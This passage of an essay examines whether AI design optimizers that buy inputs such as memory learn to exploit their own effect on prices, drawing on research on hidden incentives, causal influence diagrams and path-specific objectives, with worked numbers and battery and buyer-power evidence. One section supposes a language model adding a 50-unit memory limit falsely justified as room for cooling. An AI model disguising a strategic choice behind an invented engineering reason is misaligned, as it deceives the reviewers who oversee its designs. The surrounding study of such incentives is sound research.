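L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the straight-line example, an order of up to 100 units can raise the price by as much as 50, so P is 50. A price rise of 1 can add as much as 100 to the bill, so L is 100. The limit on the gain from steering is 20,000, while the real gain over the old-price plan is 2,500. For a much smaller buyer, with b = 0.01, the limit is 400 and the real gain is about 2. Because the limit can be far above the real gain, high power is poor evidence of how much a market model would help, though low power is good evidence that it would help little.

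Hardt and colleagues also prove that P can fall to zero with only two firms, if they offer perfect substitutes. In their model, each firm sets a threshold for accepting people, who choose the firm with the lower threshold and adjust their behaviour to pass it. Competition pushes both thresholds down to the lowest level at which a firm doesn't lose money. A firm that then raised its threshold would lose everyone to its rival, so it would change nobody's behaviour. This resembles Bertrand competition, in which two sellers undercut each other until neither has any power over the price.

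That result doesn't imply that having a rival would make OpenAI a price-taker in the memory market. It assumes all participants can switch to the other firm at no cost, whereas two large memory buyers draw on the same limited factories. In the straight-line model, two price-makers still buy less than price-takers would. Hardt and colleagues find that with many identical firms, the equilibrium approaches the stable point unless the firms collude and choose the optimal point together.

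### How the price rise enters the data

Suppose a company builds a data centre every quarter and trains a model to estimate costs from past projects. In the first quarter, the optimizer orders 100 units at the old price of 100, which raises the price to 150. The accounts record the quantity and the resulting price. In the next quarter, the optimizer plans with the price of 150 and orders 50 units, and the price falls to 125.

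Those two records are enough to calculate the slope of the supply curve, because a difference of 50 units changed the price by 25. A cost model fitted to them predicts a price of 100 + 0.5q for an order of q units. If the optimizer searches with that model, it will order 50 units, as a price-maker would. The replanning that leads a price-taker towards equilibrium also produces the data for a market model, so nobody had to write one.

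Real records are harder to learn from. In 2026 the large cloud companies all ordered more memory at once, so a cost model could easily attribute the whole market's price rise to one company's orders. If the model estimated b as 1 instead of 0.5, the optimizer would order only 33.3 units, and its surplus would be 2,222, the same as a price-taker's at the equilibrium.

Deleting the order quantities from the records may not help, because the floor area or power supply of each data centre reveals roughly how much memory it needed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a model that predicts students' grades. The model isn't given an applicant's race, but its predictions still depend on race through the high school the applicant attended.

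A small model can learn to exploit its own effect on prices. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a stock market with 20,000 small investors who follow recent trends. A controller with 162 parameters, whose only inputs were the price and its own holdings, learned a repeating cycle of trades that exploited its effect on the market. Its best return was 50 percent. But the controller had an incentive to exploit the market, unlike a design optimizer whose score uses listed prices.

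Small optimizers can also affect one another through price changes. In a simulation from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model reacted to a headline, and the price fell 8.2 percent. The model then received prices that its own agents had moved.

### Selection without a market model

Developers can also select for price-making even when no version of the optimizer predicts prices. Suppose they test two versions in separate regions. In each region, the listed price starts at 133.3, and each order sets the next quarter's price. One version is a price-taker, which orders 66.7 units and scores 2,222 every quarter. The other always orders 50 units. It scores 2,083 in the first quarter, but its smaller order lowers the price, so it scores 2,500 in each later quarter. After a year it leads by 9,583 to 8,889, and the developers keep it.

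Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this kind of effect, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to follow it given enough capacity and experience, though a particular learner may still fail to do so. In the example of the two regions, a quarterly score at listed prices hides the incentive to hold back, and the yearly comparison reveals it.

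In one of their tests, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only the current reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the setting to count only the current one were unchanged. Cooperation was more common when the replacements were more frequent.

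In another test, a program had to predict two random numbers centred on zero. The best guess was zero for both, but guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. With ordinary training, the program again did not learn to use this effect, while with population-based training it often learned to predict less accurately now to make later predictions easier.

In three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time without any selection between learners. The program usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves tended to follow earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look more rewarding than it was.

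Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, this extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, so tests of less accurate ones would not have revealed it.

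Their remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that none can benefit from its own earlier actions. If the two versions of the optimizer swapped regions every quarter, the price-taker would always face a price of 125 and score 2,813. The version that orders 50 units would face 137.5 and score 1,875, so the developers would keep the price-taker. Swapping worked well in both of the simple tests but not in the recommender. Even in the simple tests, small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

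These experiments are good evidence that selection can reveal an incentive that a learner's own training hides, but weak evidence about how often this happens in large systems. There appears to be no direct follow-up from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, Tran and Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), gives some reason for doubt. Tran and Yu trained small language models by trial and error in a simulated pricing market, and the models learned only behaviour they already tried fairly often. One profitable tactic, a price war against a rival that cheated, came up between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 answers, and no language model learned it unaided. However, a design optimizer considers smaller orders all the time, so it wouldn't need to discover an unusual tactic by chance.

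### The arrow from order to price

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to control. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and the system's decision and its score each have a place. A large buyer's diagram has two routes:

order → price → bill

order → bill

The direct arrow is there because more units cost more at any price, and the other route is there because the order also changes the price. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable, as a means to a better score, exactly when a path runs from the decision through that variable to the score. The company does have an incentive to control the price, because if it received its 50 units but the price responded as if it had ordered 40, the price would be 120 instead of 125 and the bill would be 250 lower.

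A firm quote cuts the arrow from the order to the price on the bill, because the seller set that price before the search began. The same thought experiment no longer changes the bill. In the world, however, the order still uses up the sellers' stock, so another route remains:

order → market price → next quote → next bill

An optimizer scored only on the current bill gets no benefit from lowering later quotes. If developers train it on total costs over several years, it again has an incentive to influence those quotes, even though each one is firm when issued.

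Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if that outcome helps it achieve its goal. Even if an optimizer with firm quotes and a one-purchase score raises the market price, it therefore doesn't do so intentionally.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar cut for a recommender that might manipulate its users. Developers could reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences, so that changing those preferences would gain it nothing. They warn that this model must not include the effects of earlier recommendations. A price forecast in a design optimizer's score needs the same precaution, because fitting it to prices that past orders had moved may restore the missing arrow. The diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, and their conclusions are only as reliable as the assumptions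 about what causes what.

### Leaving price effects out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a training method. Developers choose a part of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. One of the paper's examples is the market price of an asset, because influencing it deliberately may be illegal manipulation. Developers then score each action as if that part of the world had developed as it would under some default action.

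In a small example, an agent can reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person off the path into a river. If its score holds the person's position fixed, the agent takes the long way round, but it takes the short path if the person has already fallen in by accident. Similarly, an optimizer trained this way would use a fall in memory prices but would not hold back orders to cause one.

The default matters a great deal for a large buyer. In the straight-line model, the results are:

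| Default order | Price used in the score | Actual order | Actual price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
| 50 | 125 | 75 | 137.5 | 1,875 |
| 66.7 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 2,222 |
| 100 | 150 | 50 | 125 | 2,500 |

If the default is to do nothing, the optimizer gets the old price and the company ends up with no surplus. A default of 100 units happens to give the company the price-maker's full surplus. The optimizer has no motive to influence the price in any row, but whoever calculates the default prices needs a market model. Farquhar and colleagues also allow a simpler version that keeps the protected quantity at its current value, as a fixed quote does with a price.

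An earlier proposal requires the optimizer's choice to be the best one at the price that choice produces, so no default is needed. Chris Olah came up with the idea, and Taylor (2016) formalized it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. For the straight-line buyer, the answer is again the price-taking equilibrium. Taylor shows that a solution always exists if the system may choose at random between actions.

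Randomness can be necessary when designs are all or nothing. In the earlier example, the memory-heavy design needs 10 units of memory and adds 100 in value over the light one. Suppose memory costs 8 a unit if the company orders none and 12 if it orders 10. If the optimizer chooses the light design, the price is 8 and it would prefer the heavy one, but if it chooses the heavy design, the price is 12 and it would prefer the light one. The only consistent choice is to toss a coin, which makes the average price 10 and leaves the optimizer indifferent. But the heavy design really costs 120, so the coin toss loses the company 10 on average compared with the light design, which a price-maker would choose.

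Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the recommender from Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Three versions of the method each reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully harming accuracy, and each added less than 15 percent to training time. Some drift remained, as it did even with random recommendations, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. A very large memory order still raises the price for other buyers, even if the optimizer has no incentive to raise it.

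### Optimizers that already know economics

A general language model learns about supply curves, monopsony and negotiation in training, before it is given a design task. Liang and Xu had the same models play both buyer and seller in supply negotiations, so a model that designs a data centre may also be able to bargain for its parts. Fixed quotes or a market-share cap can make this knowledge useless, and careful scoring can remove the motive to use it, but the model still has it.

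Whether a model applies its knowledge to its own orders is a separate question, and the best recent evidence comes from financial trading. Tran and Yu gave language models private information about an asset's value and asked them to maximize their profit. Larger orders moved the price against the trader. The models didn't receive the price rule, but they could see the last 30 rounds. When the market became four times as deep, the best order became four times as large:

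| Trader | Order in the thin market | Order in the deep market |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.4-nano with reasoning | 0.48 | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.4-nano without reasoning | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B without reasoning | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4-nano worked out a formula for its price impact from the results of past trades. Without reasoning, its orders per unit of the asset's value hardly responded to market depth. Telling two other non-reasoning models the exact price rule barely helped them, so they had trouble applying the rule as well as discovering it.

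Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, found something similar with older models, including GPT-4, that chose how much to produce. The models saw past production, prices and profits but not the formula that connected them. When language models ran firms of different sizes, the larger firms consistently held back output, while small ones often produced at least as much as the competitive benchmark. That is roughly what price-making predicts, although the models were also keeping prices high together. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language models may also pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower a rival's future prices.

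These experiments concern traders and sellers, and nobody appears to have run the same test on a design optimizer that buys materials. Developers could easily adapt Tran and Yu's method by giving the optimizer the same listed prices in a deep market and a thin one, then comparing the designs. A price-taker would order the same amount in both, so a smaller order in the thin market would suggest that the optimizer is accounting for its own effect on the price.

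Reading the model's explanations is less reliable. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival cut its price.

The traders in these experiments needed no special training to act as price-makers, because the instruction to maximize profit gave them a reason to. The wording of a design task could have the same effect. If the task is to "minimize what we end up paying" rather than to "minimize the cost at these prices", which treats the prices as fixed, a capable model has a reason to consider how sellers will respond.

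Separating the language model from the search doesn't fully solve this. In Ding and Shang's system, the solver does no economic reasoning, but the language model that writes the problem could add a limit of 50 units of memory and justify it as a way to leave room for cooling. The company would then buy the quantity a price-maker would choose, even though every price in the formula is constant. A reviewer could catch this by asking for an engineering reason for each limit and running the search again without that limit.

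Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits mostly concerns the motive of a system that searches for designs that will win approval. Their argument about bugs depends on what the system knows. For example, a software update might accidentally replace the quoted price in the score with the final invoices from several years of purchases. A program that only multiplies quantities by listed prices would keep ordering as before, but a language model that already understands price impact could start holding back orders with its next design.

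## What a rival that models the market gains

A company that keeps its optimizer a price-taker may have to compete with companies that don't. In the straight-line model, a rival that counts its own effect on the price buys 50 units of memory at 125 and has a surplus of 2,500. How close the company comes to that surplus depends on which of the four arrangements it uses and how well people set it up.

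### One purchase under each arrangement

In the example, an order of q units gives the buyer a surplus of 100q − q². The sellers gain q²/4, the amount they receive beyond the lowest prices they would have accepted.

| Arrangement | Units | Price | Buyer's surplus | Sellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with a market model | 50 | 125 | 2,500 | 625 | 3,125 |
| Firm quote at the break-even price | 66.7 | 133.3 | 2,222 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
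| Cap of 20 units | 20 | 110 | 1,600 | 100 | 1,700 |
| Cap of 50 units | 50 | 125 | 2,500 | 625 | 3,125 |
| Ten optimizers, each counting its own impact | 64.5 | 132.3 | 2,289 | 1,041 | 3,330 |
| Human buyers who know the supply curve | 50 | 125 | 2,500, less staff costs and delay | 625 | 3,125, less the same costs |

The cap of 50 units and the human buyers match the rival because a person has worked out how much a price-maker would order. The firm quote costs the company 278, and splitting costs 211, or 278 if the ten optimizers ignore their own impact on the price.

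Human buyers can order anywhere from 33.3 to 66.7 units and still give the company a surplus of at least 2,222, which is what the break-even quote gives. They will stay in that range if their estimate of how steeply the price rises is within a factor of two of the true figure. Delay is a bigger threat to their advantage over the quote. If each month of waiting cost the company 2 percent of the surplus, a three-month purchase would erase more than half of that advantage, and a six-month purchase would erase all of it.

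The cap of 20 units costs the company 900, more than three times as much as the quote does. It also lowers the price to 110, below the rival's 125. So a cap meant to stop the optimizer from moving the price can reduce demand more than a deliberate price-maker would.

### Where the 278 comes from

Compared with a price-taker at the equilibrium, the rival loses 139 by forgoing 16.7 units that would have been worth more to it than their price. But it pays 8.33 less for each of the 50 units it still buys, which saves it 417 and leaves the net gain of 278.

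The sellers lose that 417 as well as 69 of profit on the units they no longer sell, for a total of 486. They lose 1.75 for every 1 that the rival gains, and the other 208 goes to nobody. As a share of the total surplus under price-taking, this waste is

(b / (B + 2b))²

which is (0.5 / 2)², or 6.25 percent, in the example. With other values of r, the ratio of the two slopes, the results are:

| r | Price-taker's loss, as a share of the rival's surplus | Sellers' loss, as a share of their gain | Loss of total surplus |
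|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 44% | 6.25% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% | 11% |

At an r of 0.1, price-making adds less than 1 percent to the buyer's surplus but takes away 16 percent of the sellers' gain. (In money, the sellers lose about twice what the buyer gains.)

The rival makes more money on the purchase but doesn't end up with a better data centre. Its 50 units of memory are worth 8,750 to it, while the price-taker's 66.7 are worth 11,111. Customers who compare the finished data centres may prefer the one with more memory.

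### A rival in the same market

So far, the company and its rival have each had a market to themselves. Now suppose they share one, and each has half the original buyer's needs, so its marginal value is 200 − 2q. If both are price-takers, each buys 33.3 units and has a surplus of 1,111.

One of the companies starts to model the market, including how the other responds to the price. It cuts its order to 28.6 units, and the price falls from 133.3 to 131.4. The other company, still a price-taker, buys 34.3 units at the new price. The price-maker's surplus rises to 1,143, but the price-taker's rises to 1,176.

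When two companies have equal needs, the price-taker always earns more than the price-maker in this kind of contest. Both pay the same price, but the price-taker buys the best quantity at that price, while the price-maker buys less. The price-taker could earn even more by also buying less, since two price-makers would earn 1,224 each. But a company that only worries about falling behind its rival has little reason to worry when that rival orders less.

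The price-taker faces a greater risk if sellers charge the rival less than everyone else. *Market Power in Input Markets* (Morlacco, 2019) points out that competitors may be unable to match a dominant buyer's low input prices. This is the more realistic risk in the memory market, where large customers negotiate their own terms.

### A cost to the firm or to society?

As with Lange's rule for factory managers, taking the equilibrium price as given is a private cost with a public benefit.

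That is only true if the optimizer has the right price and enough freedom to act on it. With the old price list, it orders 100 units, which leaves the company with nothing and reduces the total to 2,500. With the cap of 20 units, the total is 1,700. Both are worse for society than the price-maker's total of 3,125.

Governments may also care whether the sellers are foreign. Morlacco compares importers' buyer power to an import tariff, since both push down the price that foreign sellers receive. A government concerned only with national income might therefore tolerate that buyer power. Samsung and SK hynix are South Korean, so a US government that ignored foreign losses could welcome an American cloud company's gain of 278 even if the two sellers lost 486.

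The waste may also be larger than a model with one buyer and one market implies. Memory often passes through a server maker before it reaches a data centre, and each company along the way may hold back orders. Bizzarri (2026) notes that such distortions accumulate through a supply chain.

A large buyer that simply orders less usually breaks no competition law. US law is much stricter about rival buyers who agree on what to pay. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against such an agreement among sugar refiners that bought beets from farmers. Regulators can also challenge a merger that would leave sellers with too few buyers. In 2022 the Justice Department won an injunction that stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, after arguing that authors would receive smaller advances. In the European Union, the treaty article on dominant companies lists unfair purchase prices as a possible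 abuse, so a single buyer faces somewhat more legal risk there.

*Market Structure, Oligopsony Power, and Productivity* (Rubens, 2023) argues that competition authorities should consider the effects on suppliers even if they aim only to protect consumers, because buyer power can lead to wasted resources.

When one company's hundred copies of an optimizer hold back orders together, they legally count as a single buyer. But if a hundred companies rent the same optimizer, and its developer trains it to maximize their combined surplus, the arrangement looks much more like an illegal agreement.

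There is also an argument for leaving market power alone. *Simplified versus integrated market designs* reports that Alberta, Canada, generally lets electricity generators ask for more than their costs, on the theory that high prices will attract new power plants. Similarly, if a large buyer pushes the price of memory down, the low price should attract other buyers, who push it back up. But cheap memory also gives sellers less reason to build factories, so the theory is less reassuring when the buyer has the power.

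### Evidence from batteries

Engineers have directly compared price-taking and price-making in programs that schedule when batteries buy and sell electricity. *Community Energy Storage Management for Welfare Optimization Using a Markov Decision Process* (2020) simulated a shared battery under both assumptions. The battery earned more when its program accounted for the battery's effect on the price, and the assumption of fixed prices became less realistic as the battery's capacity grew.

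The same study used supply curves about 1,500 times as steep in the most expensive price band as in the cheapest. A battery can therefore be close to a price-taker at night and a price-maker during the evening peak, which makes a single r for the whole day misleading.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Price-Taker*, asked what happens when engineers use fixed prices to choose a battery for an 847-megawatt wind farm. They calculated a year's revenue with fixed prices, then simulated the grid with plant bids that could change the price.

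| Battery | Revenue with fixed prices | Revenue in the grid simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 84.7 megawatts for 2 hours | $24.2 million | $25.5 million |
| 847 megawatts for 10 hours | $100.4 million | $36.0 million |

For the large battery, the fixed-price figure is 178 percent too high. This is good evidence that fixed prices can badly mislead the designer of a large plant, but it doesn't measure the profit from price-making, because the fixed-price calculation also assumed that every price was known in advance and that the grid could take all the power. Both assumptions raise the estimate. The large battery did seem to change the market, since prices reached at least $100 per megawatt-hour in 114 hours of its simulation, compared with 170 hours in the fixed price list.

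The error wouldn't have changed the choice between these two batteries, because both lose money under either method and the large one loses far more. An optimizer can be very wrong about revenue and still pick the better design, though a company that had to borrow against the forecast would be in trouble.

Chen and colleagues also found that the wind farm without a battery earned 24 percent more when it varied its bids from hour to hour. The average price at its grid connection barely changed, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from price-making.

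Turning a battery's program into a price-maker takes only one extra term. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, write it as

price = price without the battery − f(power sold − power bought)

In their simplest version, f multiplies the net power sold by 10, so a half-megawatt battery at full power changes the price by 5. They assumed the 10 and left estimating it for later work. They compared profits between ways of training the program, so the results don't show how much profit the extra term adds.

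Lamp and Samano estimate that the batteries installed in California in 2018 and 2019 lowered average wholesale electricity prices by about 0.8 percent. This was their combined effect, so a typical owner at the time would have gained very little from modeling the market.

### What manufacturers pay for materials

Economists measure buyer power by comparing what one more unit of an input is worth to a firm with the price the firm pays:

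marginal value ÷ price = 1 + percentage rise in price when the order grows by 1 percent

A price-taker buys until the ratio of another unit's value to its price is 1. In the straight-line example, the rival stops at a ratio of 1.2, when another unit is worth 150 and the price is 125.

Morlacco estimated this ratio for French manufacturers between 1996 and 2007, using data on about 14,000 firms a year that both imported and exported. If a firm has no power over any price, the share of its revenue that it spends on an input should equal the percentage by which output grows when it uses 1 percent more of that input. Spending less than this suggests the firm is limiting its purchases. The firm's power over its customers also distorts the comparison, but by the same factor for every input, so it cancels out when Morlacco compares imported materials with domestic ones.

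The average ratio was 1.35 for imported materials and 0.99 for domestic ones. On these figures, a price-taking optimizer would have cost a typical French manufacturer almost nothing on domestic materials but a good deal more on imports. The relative ratio also varied by industry, from 0.95 in pulp and paper to 2.13 in transport equipment other than motor vehicles.

Some of the apparent buyer power could reflect the fixed cost of finding foreign suppliers, or differences in technology. But Morlacco's main results held in a check for firms' choice of source countries, and firms with a larger share of purchases in a market paid lower prices. The separate figures for imported and domestic materials are less certain than the comparison between them because they also depend on an estimate of firms' profit margins.

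Morlacco calculates that removing this buyer power would raise the productive efficiency of French manufacturing by 2 to 5 percent and its output by about 1 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6.25 percent loss in the straight-line example, which measures surplus in one market. Dutch manufacturers also pay less for materials than the materials are worth to them at the margin, according to *Wage markups and buyer power in intermediate input markets*.

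Rubens studied a more extreme case. In 2002 China's tobacco regulator ordered the closure of state-owned cigarette makers that produced fewer than 100,000 cases a year, and encouraged other small ones to merge. The number of manufacturers fell from 340 in 1999 to 167 in 2006. Farmers could not sell their leaf outside their local market, so Rubens could compare places that lost buyers with places that didn't.

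Leaf prices at manufacturers in the affected markets fell by 50 percent relative to the others, while factory wages didn't change significantly. Rubens estimates that the median manufacturer paid farmers about half the marginal value of their leaf to the manufacturer. The closures increased the gap between value and price by 37 percent on average. They also reduced total productivity in the affected provinces by 42 percent relative to the others, mainly because production was spread inefficiently among the remaining firms.

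This is strong evidence that having fewer independent buyers can lower what sellers receive. It also indirectly supports splitting, provided the separate buyers really are independent. It applies less to memory makers because they can sell anywhere in the world, whereas Chinese tobacco farmers had trouble moving away or changing crops.

The tobacco market also had an official price list, with 40 grades of leaf, but it didn't protect the farmers because the manufacturers decided the grade of each delivery. A fixed price for a design optimizer has a similar weakness if the buyer can dispute the quality after delivery.

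In both countries, people were buying this way long before companies had AI agents, so human buyers can probably provide much of the advantage of price-making. The estimates don't show whether they did it by ordering less, bargaining harder or buying from sellers who had nowhere else to sell.

### Gains the straight-line model leaves out

The rival in the model can save money only by ordering less. Real companies have other ways, some worth much more than 278.

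One gain comes from buying early. Suppose the whole supply curve is about to rise by 30. A price-maker that waits will buy 35 units and have a surplus of 1,225, while a price-taker that has already accepted a firm quote of 133.3 keeps its surplus of 2,222. Even a price-taking optimizer could use a forecast of the general price level. But sellers make forecasts too, and will charge more for an early quote if they expect the rise. Human buyers can provide this gain only if they see the shortage coming before the sellers do, or if a seller badly needs a guaranteed customer.

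Bargaining could be worth more than price-making even without a shortage. A perfect negotiator who paid each seller the lowest price it would accept could buy 66.7 units for 7,778, giving the company a surplus of 3,333. That is 1,111 more than the price-taker gets, an advantage four times the rival's, and no total surplus is lost. No real buyer would get all of this gain. It depends more than the other gains on understanding the sellers, so it is also the best one to leave to human buyers.

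A large customer can also persuade sellers to build new factories by making a long commitment to buy. If that commitment halved the slope of the supply curve, a price-taker would buy 80 units at 120 and have a surplus of 3,200, far more than the rival gets with the original curve. A company known for holding back orders may find it harder to persuade a memory maker to build. Human buyers can negotiate such commitments, as the customers with five-year memory contracts have done, but they need to know years in advance how much memory the designs will use.

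Human buyers can't redesign a server to avoid an input before its price rises. They may know that one kind of memory will soon be scarce, but they don't know which circuit boards would have to change. The optimizer can work that out without a market model if the buyers give it a low price and a high price for each kind of memory and ask for a design that does well at both. The buyers have to ask early enough, so they need regular contact with the designers long before there is anything to buy.

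### Which arrangements work together

Firm quotes and human buyers work well together because the buyers can choose the quantity limit for each price. The main difficulty is that quotes can expire before the buyers finish. Issuing a purchase order takes a median of two days, more than a quarter of a seven-day quote, and an 11-day negotiation would outlast the quote entirely. Managers can avoid some of this delay by approving limits before the quotes arrive, such as up to 50 units at no more than 125 each, so that buyers can accept any suitable offer the same day.

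Caps work badly with bulk discounts. With the earlier prices of $10 a part, or $9 for orders of at least 1,000, a cap of 950 parts makes the company pay $9,500 for 950 parts when 1,000 would cost $9,000. A yearly cap would allow one large order, but placing it could disturb the market that day. The company could ask the seller to deliver monthly batches at the discounted price, which gives the seller time to produce the parts.

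Whoever sets a cap may also know more than the company it restricts. In *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence*, Qi and Xu (2025) tested limits set by the grid operator on the prices batteries could ask for their power. In a simulation based on New England's grid, the limits cut the system's cost by an average of 0.17 percent and raised the batteries' profits by about 10 percent, presumably because owners stopped holding out for prices that never came. The limits applied to prices, not quantities, but they show that a cap needn't cost the buyer or seller anything if whoever sets it has a good model of the market.

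Splitting without a joint cap can be as bad as having one large optimizer with an old price list. Ten small optimizers that each order 10 units at the old price still order 100 in total. A cap of 20 units on each optimizer wouldn't limit any of them, but a joint cap of 50 would give the company the full 2,500.

Even optimizers that account for their own effect on prices can order too much for their collective good. *Impact of storage competition on energy markets* (2016) found that several large batteries, each maximizing its own income, compete away part of their combined profit. In *Price impact and long-term profitability of energy storage* (2024), a very large amount of storage eliminates price fluctuations, so there is no profit left in buying at low prices and selling at high ones. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) studies a similar problem with data centres that shift their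 computing to whenever power is cheap, and recalculates what batteries could earn at the resulting prices.

Someone has to divide a joint cap. Equal shares are simple and may be good enough. In the earlier example of two data centres sharing 100 units of memory, the best split was 60 and 40, with a total value of 6,600, while an equal split produces 6,500. That 1.5 percent loss might well be preferable to running several more rounds of shadow prices, but the loss would be larger if one centre needed most of the memory.
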